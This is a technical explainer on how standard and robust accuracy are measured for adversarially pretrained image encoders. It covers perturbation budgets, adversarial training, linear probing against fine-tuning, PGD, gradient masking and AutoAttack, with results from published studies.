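# Standard accuracy and adversarial robustness in judging adversarially pretrained vision models

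## What standard accuracy and robust accuracy measure

An adversarially pretrained vision model is an image encoder trained, before its final task is known, to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Researchers judge such a model by its standard accuracy and its robust accuracy. Standard accuracy (SA), also called clean or natural accuracy, is the share of ordinary test images it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy (RA) is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may slightly alter each image.

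The classifier behind these numbers has two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The head, which is usually much smaller, turns the features into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. Developers keep the two parts separate because the encoder takes most of the computation to train. They pretrain it once on a large collection of images, then fit a new head for each new task. An encoder like this doesn't assign classes by itself, so it has no standard or robust accuracy until someone adds a way to choose among classes.

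### Adversarial examples and the budget

The need to measure robust accuracy alongside standard accuracy goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that someone could change a network's prediction at will by altering a test image imperceptibly. The paper named the altered images adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that making such images takes little computation. Their method uses the model's loss, which is high when the answer is wrong and which training reduces. It finds whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, then shifts every value in that direction by the same small amount, ε. One such step changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, with a shift about as small as an 8-bit image file can record.

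Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples by considering a model that adds up n pixel values with weights of average size m. If every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by εmn, and n is in the thousands even for a thumbnail. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. They tested the difference on handwritten digits. A network trained on randomly noised images still misclassified 86.2% of their adversarial examples, only slightly fewer than the 89.4% for a network without such training. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

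An attacker who could change an image without limit would fool any classifier or person, so evaluations set a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. If δ is the list of changes to all the pixel values, its ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change, and its ℓ2 norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A budget of "8/255 in ℓ∞" lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value in an image by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. Each pixel of a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, which an 8-bit file stores as whole numbers from 0 to 255. When these values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one step is 1/255, so the budget allows 8 steps. A red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, and every other value may also move by up to 8 steps at the same time.

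An ℓ2 budget instead limits the total size of the change. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and so 3,072 values. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change every value by a little over 2 steps or change a single value by half its range. The largest change within the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so robust accuracies under the two budgets are not comparable. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted both budgets for the CIFAR-10 part of its public leaderboard, and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, a larger benchmark with a thousand classes. These values were already common in the literature and are small enough that the picture's correct label should stay the same.

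The budget is part of the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals (any wrong answer, or a particular one), capabilities (here, the budget) and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker does not. Without a stated threat model, a robust accuracy is hardly a claim, since nobody could say what would refute it. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets give a highly limited picture of real threats, but they argue for using them anyway because a model that fails against changes of a few steps per pixel will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

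### The two accuracies

Let f(x) be the class that the whole classifier, encoder and head together, gives to image x, and let y be the correct label. Then, for images and labels drawn at random from the population of interest,

SA = P[ f(x) = y ]

RA = P[ f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

In practice, both probabilities are measured as fractions of a test set. Because the model must be correct for every allowed δ, a single harmful one makes the image count as a failure, however unlikely that δ is to occur by chance. Random testing is a poor way to find such cases. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

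A classifier that labels eight of ten unmodified test images correctly has a standard accuracy (SA) of 80%. If an attacker then alters the images within the allowed budget and the classifier still labels five correctly, its measured robust accuracy (RA) is 50%.

True RA cannot exceed SA, because δ = 0 is one of the allowed changes. Leaving an image alone is always within budget, so the two images that the classifier got wrong at the start already count as lost, and only the other eight are in play. (An attack may by accident push one of the two into its correct class. A proper count ignores this.)

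The 50% is an upper bound on the true RA. The attack found harmful changes to three images, but its failure on the remaining five does not prove that no such changes exist. A better attack might break one more, lowering the figure to 40%, but no further attack could raise it. Papers also differ, as Carlini and colleagues note, on whether an adversarial example must start from a correctly classified image. This can confuse readers, because the five surviving images are 50% of all ten but 62.5% of the eight that were classified correctly before the attack. RA as defined above is measured over all ten.

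Computing a model's exact robust accuracy would mean ruling out every allowed δ for every image. Croce and colleagues note that this is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that nobody knows a fast general method. Certification methods prove for some of the images that no allowed change can alter the model's answer. This gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, though often one far below the true value.

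In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) attacked one of their CIFAR-10 models with PGD (projected gradient descent), which takes many small steps to increase the loss and brings the perturbation back within the budget after each. As they raised the number of steps per image from 20 to 40 to 100, the upper bound on the same model's RA fell from 40.27% to 39.80% to 39.74%. The small drop suggests that more steps would lower it only a little further, but it doesn't show how the model would perform against a different kind of attack.

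### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put in place of each image the worst version of it that the budget allows:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is an attack that holds the weights fixed and finds the δ that makes the loss L as large as possible. The outer minimum is training, which changes the weights to reduce the loss on these altered images, averaged over the data (the E). The two steps alternate, and each new batch of images needs a fresh attack because the weights have changed and the old perturbations may no longer increase the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on an even mixture of clean images and images altered by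 a single gradient step. Mądry and colleagues train on the altered images and use PGD for the inner problem.

If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no allowed change can fool the model on that image, so it counts toward robust accuracy. PGD finds a high loss, but that loss isn't guaranteed to be the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. PGD is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the true maximum, at least among attacks that rely on gradients.

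Their CIFAR-10 model reached 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks in their own tests. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench now reaches 75.28% against AutoAttack at 8/255, with an SA of 93.6%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble of attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) say in *Double Visual Defense* that the extra computation for adversarial training is often five to ten times that of ordinary training, which is a good reason to do it once, in pretraining, and reuse the result. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that robustness can carry over to a new task without further adversarial training for a simplified network on artificial data, but the evidence for image encoders is experimental.

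### Pretraining without labels

The min-max formula needs a label y for every image, and pretraining data often have none. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem with Robust Contrastive Learning (RoCL), which trains the network to identify which image in the batch it has been given, rather than the image's class.

RoCL builds on ordinary contrastive learning, in the version known as SimCLR. From each image x the program makes two views, v and v′, by random cropping, flipping and colour changes. They look different but come from the same picture. The encoder, followed by a small extra network called the projector, turns each view into a vector of 128 numbers, and the similarity of two views is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The loss for v is

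L(v) = −log( S⁺ / (S⁺ + S⁻) )

where S⁺ is exp(similarity/τ) for the matching view v′, called the positive; S⁻ is the sum of the same expression over views of other images, called the negatives; and τ is a constant. The loss is low when v lies close to v′ and far from everything else. With a single negative, τ = 0.5, and similarities of 0.9 to the positive and 0.1 to the negative, it comes to 0.18. Swap the two similarities and it comes to 1.78.

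PGD keeps the weights fixed, uses no labels, and searches within the budget around v for the perturbation δ that raises this loss the most. The perturbed view ṽ = v + δ looks the same as v to a person, but its vector is farther from that of v′ and closer to those of other pictures, so the network mistakes one image for another.

The training step then pulls the views back together. Kim and colleagues add ṽ to the positives of v, so that S⁺ has one term for v′ and one for ṽ. They also add a second loss, with a weight λ, in which ṽ takes the place of v and has v′ as its only positive:

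total loss = L(v; positives v′ and ṽ) + λ · L(ṽ; positive v′)

Lowering this total pulls the three vectors closer together and away from the negatives. The next batch gets new views and new perturbations. After pretraining, the developers discard the projector and train a head on top of the encoder, this time with labels.

RoCL's resistance to attacks on class labels is an experimental finding. Its objective doesn't guarantee this resistance, because RoCL trains only against attacks that confuse one image with another, before the classification head exists. On CIFAR-10, with a small network (ResNet-18) and a PGD attack at 8/255, the plain SimCLR encoder scored 91.25% clean and 0.63% under attack, while RoCL scored 83.71% and 40.27%. Adversarial training with labels, on the same network, scored 81.63% and 44.50%, so RoCL's robust accuracy was about four points lower without labels. The quantity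 that the attack maximises can make a much larger difference. When Kim and colleagues built the perturbations from cosine similarity alone, robust accuracy fell to 9.30%, though mean squared error did almost as well as the contrastive loss.

Later work keeps the min-max form but changes the loss again. Wang and colleagues pretrained an encoder, ΔCLIP, on web-scale pairs of images and captions. Their perturbations make an image match the wrong caption, and the encoder learns to match it to the right one despite them. Such a model can classify without a fitted head by comparing an image's features with those of the class names written as text. On ImageNet, ΔCLIP scores 74.8% clean and 60.0% at 4/255, while OpenAI's non-robust CLIP scores 76.6% and 0%. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) put encoders with this kind of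 image-text pretraining into language models that accept images. They found that these models were more robust than ones using an encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet alone. They attribute the gain more to the captions than to the scale of pretraining, although the encoders they compared differed in both.

### Adversarial pretraining without robustness as its aim

Some methods called adversarial pretraining have a purpose other than robustness. Qi and Shah (2022) open their survey, *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, by addressing what they consider a common misunderstanding about this. RoCL perturbs the pixels of individual images to gain robustness. Other methods leave the pixels unchanged and introduce the adversary at the feature level, to learn features that work better on later tasks with ordinary images.

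AdCo is the survey's leading example. Some versions of contrastive learning keep their negatives in a memory bank, a store of feature vectors from earlier images. AdCo treats the stored vectors as adjustable and moves them in whatever direction raises the contrastive loss, which is towards the vectors of the current images. The closer a negative already lies, the stronger the push. Crude low-level features no longer suffice to tell an image from its negatives, and the encoder has to learn finer ones. At no point does it train on an image that an attacker has perturbed, and Qi and Shah state that AdCo's training does not aim at robustness to such images. The results they report for it are on clean ImageNet pictures: 72.8% after 800 passes through the data, against 71.1% for MoCo v2, which uses a memory bank of ordinary negatives. (Both are older figures for a linear head on a mid-sized network.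 The best ordinary ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 91.0%.)

Sorting methods by whether they act on pixels or features usually works, but the survey's tables contain exceptions. CLAE perturbs pixels much as RoCL does, yet the tables list only its standard accuracy. ADIOS also acts on the input, by learning which parts of a picture to hide, but it is meant to produce better general features. Looking for a robust accuracy with a stated budget is safer than going by a method's name. The survey gives no robust accuracy for AdCo, though it may well be close to zero, as SimCLR's is.

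## Attaching a classifier to the encoder and measuring standard accuracy

With one head, RoCL's encoder scored 83.71% on clean images and 40.27% under attack. When Kim and colleagues trained a different head on the same frozen encoder, the scores became 80.43% and 47.69%. Because the scores depend on the head as well as the encoder, anyone comparing encoders needs to know which weights, if any, each evaluator trained to get from features to classes, and whether they used clean or attacked images.

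### Training only a linear head

In linear probing, the evaluator freezes the encoder and trains a single linear layer on labelled images. If h(x) is the list of features for image x, the head gives class c the score

s_c(x) = w_c · h(x) + b_c

which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Training adjusts only the weights w_c and the constants b_c, normally on clean images. A ResNet-18 encoder produces 512 features, so a head for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 has 10 × 513 = 5,130 adjustable numbers, against about 11 million in the encoder.

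A head this small can only draw flat boundaries through the space of features. High SA after linear probing therefore means that the encoder already puts the classes in separate regions. RA is informative because the head has trained on no attacked images, so the resistance to attack comes from the encoder. (The attack works on the two parts together. PGD follows the gradient from the class scores back through the head and the encoder to the pixels, so a new head also means new adversarial images.)

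Adversarial linear probing also keeps the encoder frozen, but trains the head on attacked images. Kim and colleagues, who call it robust linear evaluation, solve the min-max problem of adversarial training by updating only w and b. They ran ten PGD steps per image at 8/255. With a ResNet-18 encoder, RoCL's RA rose by 7.4 points and its SA fell by 3.3. The trade-off was worse with the larger ResNet-50, where RA rose by only 1.8 points, from 43.56% to 45.33%, while SA fell by 5.2, from 85.99% to 80.79%. The ResNet-18 model also became less robust to some other attacks. Under an ℓ1 attack, which limits the total size of all the changes, its RA dropped from 79.21% to 77.31%.

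An invented example shows how a head can gain robustness from fixed features. Suppose that two classes have average values of +2 and −2 on feature A and +1 and −1 on feature B, with the same spread around each average, and that an attacker can shift A by 3 and B by 0.5. A head trained on clean images gives A about twice the weight of B, because A separates the classes better. A typical image of the positive class scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, but the attacker can lower the score by 2 × 3 + 1 × 0.5 = 6.5, which makes it negative and the prediction wrong. If the head uses only B, the typical image scores 1 and the attacker can lower the score by only 0.5, so the prediction stays correct. However, this head makes more mistakes on clean images because it ignores the feature that best separates the classes.

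If every useful feature were like A, no choice of weights would help. Experiments suggest that ordinary encoders are roughly in this situation. Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024), in *ProFeAT*, took an ordinary CIFAR-100 model with an SA of 80.86% and an RA of 0%, and gave it an adversarially trained linear head. SA fell to 80.10% and RA stayed at 0%. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, did the same with ordinary encoders pretrained on ImageNet. RA remained below 5% on both CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 object categories. Switching to CLIP, with its much larger pretraining set, did not help. A substantial RA after adversarial linear probing is therefore good evidence that the encoder itself is robust, although the head may have contributed some of it.

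### Updating the whole network

Full fine-tuning adds a new head to the pretrained model and updates all the weights on the labelled task, using clean images in the standard version. Addepalli and colleagues tried standard full fine-tuning on a CIFAR-100 model trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training whose loss rewards both accuracy on clean images and agreement between the model's outputs on clean and attacked ones. SA rose from 60.22% to 76.11%, while RA fell from 28.67% to 0.37%. The clean loss does not penalise features that shift under attack, and the large gain in SA suggests that such features are useful on ordinary images.

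Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, left standard full fine-tuning out of their comparison because the resulting robust accuracy (RA) shows very little about how robust the encoder was before fine-tuning, although the standard accuracy (SA) does show how good a starting point the encoder is for ordinary tasks.

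Retraining only the last layers harms robustness much less than full fine-tuning does. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019), robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models kept their robustness when their deepest blocks were retrained on clean images, and gained slightly when only the very end of the network was retrained. The loss under full fine-tuning must then come largely from changes to earlier layers, which linear probing does not change.

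Adversarial full fine-tuning also updates every weight, but it trains on attacked images, so the encoder gets a further round of adversarial training with the final task's labels. Fan and colleagues put five ResNet-18 encoders for CIFAR-10 through both this procedure and linear probing on clean images. The supervised encoder had been adversarially pretrained with labels. AP-DPE pretrains on puzzles such as identifying how far an image has been rotated. RoCL, ACL and AdvCL are contrastive methods. AdvCL, Fan and colleagues' own method, adds adversarial training on substitute labels obtained by clustering the images. Robust accuracy (RA) is measured against 20 steps of PGD at 8/255; AutoAttack gives lower figures throughout.

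| Pretraining | SA, linear probing | RA, linear probing | SA, adversarial full fine-tuning | RA, adversarial full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 79.77% | 44.40% | 79.86% | 49.89% |
| AP-DPE | 78.30% | 18.22% | 81.19% | 51.52% |
| RoCL | 79.90% | 39.54% | 81.01% | 51.35% |
| ACL | 77.88% | 42.87% | 82.19% | 52.82% |
| AdvCL | 80.85% | 50.45% | 83.62% | 52.77% |

Under linear probing, the best and worst RA are 32.2 points apart. After adversarial full fine-tuning they are 2.9 points apart, and the order has changed. AP-DPE, which was last by 21 points, is now third, while the supervised encoder has dropped from second to last. Only the differences in RA shrink. The range of SA grows a little, from 3.0 points to 3.8. (As absolute scores these are history, well below those of RobustBench's current CIFAR-10 leader.)

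AP-DPE's 33-point rise shows how much of the final RA can come from fine-tuning. To separate this from the encoder's contribution, Hua and colleagues trained the same robust encoder on Caltech-256 with clean images and then with attacked ones. The attacked images accounted for 99% of the final RA with full fine-tuning but 13% with a linear head, where the rest was already present after clean training. Ordinary encoders can also gain some robustness from adversarial full fine-tuning, which was the most effective of the six adversarial methods they tried on such encoders. An encoder with a good RA after this procedure may therefore have had no robustness at the start.

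### Classifying without training a head

A nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN) has no weights to train. The evaluator runs every labelled training image through the encoder once and stores the features. Each test image then gets the label that wins a vote among the k stored images with the most similar features. *Global-Local Self-Distillation for Visual Representation Learning* (2022) uses k = 20, and Addepalli and colleagues use k = 10. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024) remarks that kNN could be called the most direct test of an encoder because it needs no training.

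High SA with kNN means that images of the same class lie near each other in the encoder's feature space, whether or not a flat boundary could separate the classes. Addepalli and colleagues compared their method, ProFeAT, with an earlier one, DeACL. Both train a robust encoder to imitate the features of an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, ProFeAT's SA was 87.44% and DeACL's 83.60% with a linear head, but 87.38% and 87.00% with kNN. DeACL's features held nearly as much information about the classes as ProFeAT's, but in a form that a linear head could not fully use.

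RA is harder to measure with kNN because the neighbours' vote changes in jumps, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Addepalli and colleagues generated the adversarial images against a linear head, then tested the kNN classifier on them. ProFeAT's RA was 55.77% with kNN and 52.24% with the linear head. They warn that the higher figure reflects a weaker attack, which targeted the linear head rather than the kNN classifier.

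Zero-shot classification needs no labelled training images, but it works only for image-text models such as CLIP. The evaluator writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model's text encoder turns it into a vector t_c. The classifier picks the class whose t_c has the highest cosine similarity to h(x). The vectors t_c play the same role as the weights w_c in a linear head, but they are computed from the class phrases.

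A zero-shot score depends on the text encoder and the wording of each class as well as on the image encoder. Rewording a class changes its vector, which can change both SA and RA while the image encoder stays the same. ΔCLIP's ImageNet scores are zero-shot, and a linear head trained on ImageNet labels might give quite different scores for the same image encoder.

### Linear probing or full fine-tuning as the fair test

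Addepalli and colleagues use linear probing for their main results and argue that it accurately compares what different pretraining methods have learned. They say adversarial full fine-tuning changes the encoder so much that the result may depend on the length of the fine-tuning, the learning rate, and how heavily the loss weights robustness relative to clean accuracy.

Kim and colleagues' results support this concern. They fine-tuned RoCL encoders adversarially in three ways. The usual adversarial training gave an SA of 80.26% and an RA of 40.77%, so the model was hardly more robust than the frozen encoder with a clean linear head. TRADES gave 84.55% and 43.85%, and adversarial training with an added self-supervised loss gave 91.34% and 49.66%. With the same pretraining method, SA therefore varied by 11 points and RA by 9, while the five different methods in Fan and colleagues' table differ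 in RA by no more than 3 points.

Linear probing is less prone than full fine-tuning to catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to resist single-step attacks but loses its resistance to PGD. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) tested whether a single gradient step could replace PGD in adversarial training on Caltech-256. Full fine-tuning overfit in this way at large perturbation budgets, but linear probing never did.

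The case for full fine-tuning is that a frozen encoder's score may be a poor guide for users who will update the whole encoder. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) compared seven fine-tuning strategies on six datasets and found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness throughout. It describes full fine-tuning as widely used for adapting pretrained vision models, despite its cost. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) attributes a stronger form of the argument to the paper on masked autoencoders (MAE), a method that pretrains by filling in hidden parts of pictures: linear-probing results are uncorrelated with results after fine-tuning, and they miss features that are strong but not linear.

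Researchers also tend to choose the test that favours their own method. According to *Know Your Self-supervised Learning* (2023), most researchers working on discriminative pretraining, which includes contrastive learning, prefer linear evaluation, while most working on generative pretraining, such as MAE, prefer fine-tuning. Qi and Shah cite evidence that each kind of pretraining does better on the test its developers prefer.

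A clean linear head is better evidence about adversarial pretraining itself, because any robustness it reveals has to come from the encoder. For a user who plans adversarial full fine-tuning, scores after that procedure are more relevant, and a large lead in RA under linear probing will probably shrink. The two procedures can also be combined. Hua and colleagues trained an adversarial linear head first and then fine-tuned the whole network, which raised RA on CIFAR-10 to 60.85%, from 59.12% when starting with a random head.

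### Measuring standard accuracy

Measuring SA only requires counting the completed classifier's correct answers, but neither the encoder nor the head may have been trained on the test images. CIFAR-10 provides separate sets of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images for this purpose. Pretraining the encoder on the test images would compromise the result even if the labels weren't used.

Deciding how to train the head also requires separate images. Addepalli and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, with equal numbers from each class, and used accuracy on these to decide when to stop training. If they had used test accuracy instead, the reported score would have been partly due to luck.

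Preprocessing has to be identical for SA and RA, and the attacker's budget has to apply to the original pixels. Many models normalise their input by subtracting an average from each colour value and dividing by a standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25, a pixel change of 8/255 becomes 32/255 after normalisation. An evaluator who applied the 8/255 budget to the normalised values would therefore allow the attacker to change the original pixels by only 2/255, and the measured RA would be too high. Hua and colleagues avoid this by building resizing and normalisation into the model, so that the attack perturbs the original image.

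Both accuracies must also come from the same network. This requirement is easy to break with a method like ACL, which keeps two sets of normalisation layers during pretraining, one for clean images and one for attacked ones. Measuring SA with one set and RA with the other would combine the strengths of two different classifiers, and a user who doesn't know which images an attacker has altered could not reproduce the result.

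Attacks are slow, so an evaluator may run them on only part of the test set. The evaluator should then measure SA on that same part, so that the difference between SA and RA equals the share of images that the model classifies correctly before the attack but not after it. If the evaluator measures SA and RA on different images, some of the difference could come from one set being easier.

Even a faultless count has a sampling error, because another draw of test images would have given a slightly different score. Each image is either right or wrong, which gives a variance of p(1 − p) if p is the true accuracy. Averaging over n independent images divides the variance by n, so the standard error is

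√( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, where it is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.5 points for 10,000. At p = 0.8 it is about 1.3 and 0.4 points. The measured score falls within two standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time, so an accuracy of 50% on 1,000 images is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction. That is as large as the whole range of RA among Fan and colleagues' fine-tuned models. They used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which reduces the error, but ACL's lead of 0.05 points over AdvCL is still a difference of only five images.

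Comparing two encoders on the same images is more precise than the formula suggests, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. The precision depends on how often only one of the two classifiers is right. If this happens on 10% of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.3 points. If each encoder were tested on a separate set of that size, with both accuracies near 50%, it would be 0.7 points.

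The formula leaves out variation between training runs. When Addepalli and colleagues ran ProFeAT three times on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, SA had a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Results from different groups can differ much more. Kim and colleagues report an SA of 83.71% for RoCL with a clean linear head on the same dataset and type of network, while Fan and colleagues report 79.90%. That gap is about seven standard errors, so it almost certainly comes from how the two groups trained or tested the model. It is also larger than any difference in SA between the five pretraining methods under linear probing.

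## Measuring robust accuracy with PGD and checking it with stronger attacks

Most evaluators first measure RA with projected gradient descent (PGD), which needs little computation and works well on many models. When PGD works badly, the measured RA can be far too high, in some published cases by more than 30 percentage points.

### How PGD works

For an image x with correct label y and an ℓ∞ budget of ε, PGD goes through these steps:

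1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around x.
2. Run this point through the encoder and the head, compute the loss, and trace it back through both to the pixels. The result is the gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel value must move to increase the loss.
3. Shift every pixel value by a fixed step size, α, in that direction.
4. Project the result back into the budget. Any value that has moved more than ε from its original returns to the nearest allowed value, and every value stays between 0 and 1.
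5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then perhaps start again from another random point.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

x_{k+1} = Π( x_k + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_k, y)) )

where θ stands for the weights of encoder and head, which stay fixed, and Π is the projection. The image counts as robust if no run produces a wrong answer. The formula uses only the sign of the gradient because an ℓ∞ budget lets every value move by the full ε, however little that value contributes. With an ℓ2 budget, the attack moves along the gradient itself, and the projection shortens the total change to length ε.

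A linear classifier with three inputs illustrates the kind of change that PGD searches for. Suppose its weights are (2, −1, 1), it chooses the positive class when the score is above zero, and an image of that class scores 0.3. With ε = 0.1, the best attack lowers the first and third inputs by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. The score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.4, to −0.1, and the prediction flips. No allowed change lowers the score further, because every input has already moved as far as it can in the harmful direction. If an attacker moved each input up or down by 0.1 at random, the prediction would flip only one time in eight.

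PGD reaches the same point more slowly. Suppose α is 0.04 and the random start changes the inputs by (0.05, −0.02, 0.10), raising the score to 0.52. The next five steps bring it to 0.36, 0.20, 0.04, −0.06 and −0.10. An evaluator who stopped after three steps would count the image as robust.

In this example the gradient points the same way everywhere, but in a neural network it changes from point to point. PGD therefore has to recompute it at every step and can get stuck where no small step raises the loss, even when a harmful change exists elsewhere in the budget. Restarting from a different point gives PGD another chance to find that change.

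Two people can therefore attack the same model with "PGD at 8/255" and get different results. To make an RA interpretable, an evaluator has to state:

- the norm and the budget ε, which define the RA in question
- the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts and the loss, which determine how thorough the search was
- the number of test images, which determines the sampling error

The number of steps should be judged together with the step size, because an attack has to travel 2ε to cross from one edge of the budget to the other. In the example above, that takes five steps. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for automated robustness testing, uses 100 steps of about 2/255 at a budget of 8/255, enough to cross about twelve times. The number of images affects the precision of the RA estimate. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attacks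 1,024 images, so an RA near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

### Gradient masking

PGD follows the gradient, so if the gradient doesn't lead towards harmful changes, PGD will miss them, however many there are and however many steps it takes. This problem is known as gradient masking, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause it. The defence may include an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding. It may act at random, so that each gradient is partly noise. Or it may run the image through so many successive computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

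Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness but gave no mathematical guarantee of it. Seven relied on gradient masking. Using attacks designed to get around the masking, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking.

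The usual loss, cross-entropy, can also cause gradient masking by accident. It equals −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. If the correct class scores 5 and two others score 3 and 1, p is 87%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the classifier's answers unchanged but shrinks the probabilities of the wrong classes to about 10⁻⁸⁷ or less. A computer using 32-bit numbers rounds these to zero, so the gradient is also zero and PGD cannot move. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found almost exactly this fault in a published CIFAR-10 model and saw that nearly all of its gradient entries were zero until they divided its scores by a constant.

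Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, although a white-box attacker could use the same method and has more information besides.
- Some images survive even when the budget is unlimited. An attacker who may change anything can replace the whole picture, so RA should fall to zero.
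- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds harmful changes where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

A properly working white-box attack should win each of these comparisons. Carlini and colleagues include similar comparisons in their 2019 guidelines. They also ask evaluators to use several kinds of attack, check that each has converged, and adapt attacks to the defence.

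If a model shows any of these signs, it needs to be tested with a better attack. Athalye and colleagues concede that a model may still have masked gradients even if it shows none of them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers who treat the five signs as a sufficient test in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They are mainly concerned with defences that inject random noise into the network. These defences often get most of their apparent robustness from masking.

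### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that nobody would have to tune an attack for each new model. It runs four attacks with fixed settings.

APGD-CE is PGD with cross-entropy loss and an automatic step size. The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the allowed perturbation range. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point it has found. The attack takes 100 steps.

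APGD-T uses the same step rule with another loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form,

DLR = −( z_y − max z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

where z_y is the score of the correct class, max z_i is the highest score among the wrong ones, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. For the scores 5, 3 and 1, it equals −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. If all the scores are 100 times larger, it is still −0.5, so large scores can't make its gradient vanish. APGD-T uses a version of this loss that aims for one particular wrong class, and it tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes there are.

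FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) also uses gradients, but it looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the classifier's prediction, and it succeeds if that change fits within the budget. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image, keeps those that bring the classifier closer to a mistake, and stops after 5,000 queries.

The new loss lowers measured RA more than the new step rule does. Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 models, and the most successful version of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy left an average RA of 54.84%. Switching to the automatic step size lowered this to 54.00%, while keeping ordinary PGD and switching to the basic DLR loss lowered it to 50.47%. Making both changes lowered it to 48.53%.

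An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, since one successful attack shows that the model can be fooled on that image. Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 models, listed here by first author, show how much a single attack can miss. The budget is 8/255 for the first two models and 0.031, which is almost identical, for the other two.

| Model | SA | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | RA first reported |
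|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Chan | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

Atzmon's model is the one with vanishing gradients, and APGD-CE breaks almost none of its images. FAB performs poorly on Chan's model and finds no adversarial examples for Xiao's. Square succeeds more often on Xiao's model than the gradient-based attacks do, which is one of the warning signs. The combined robust accuracy for Xiao's model is about two points lower than under Square alone, because the other attacks break some images that Square misses.

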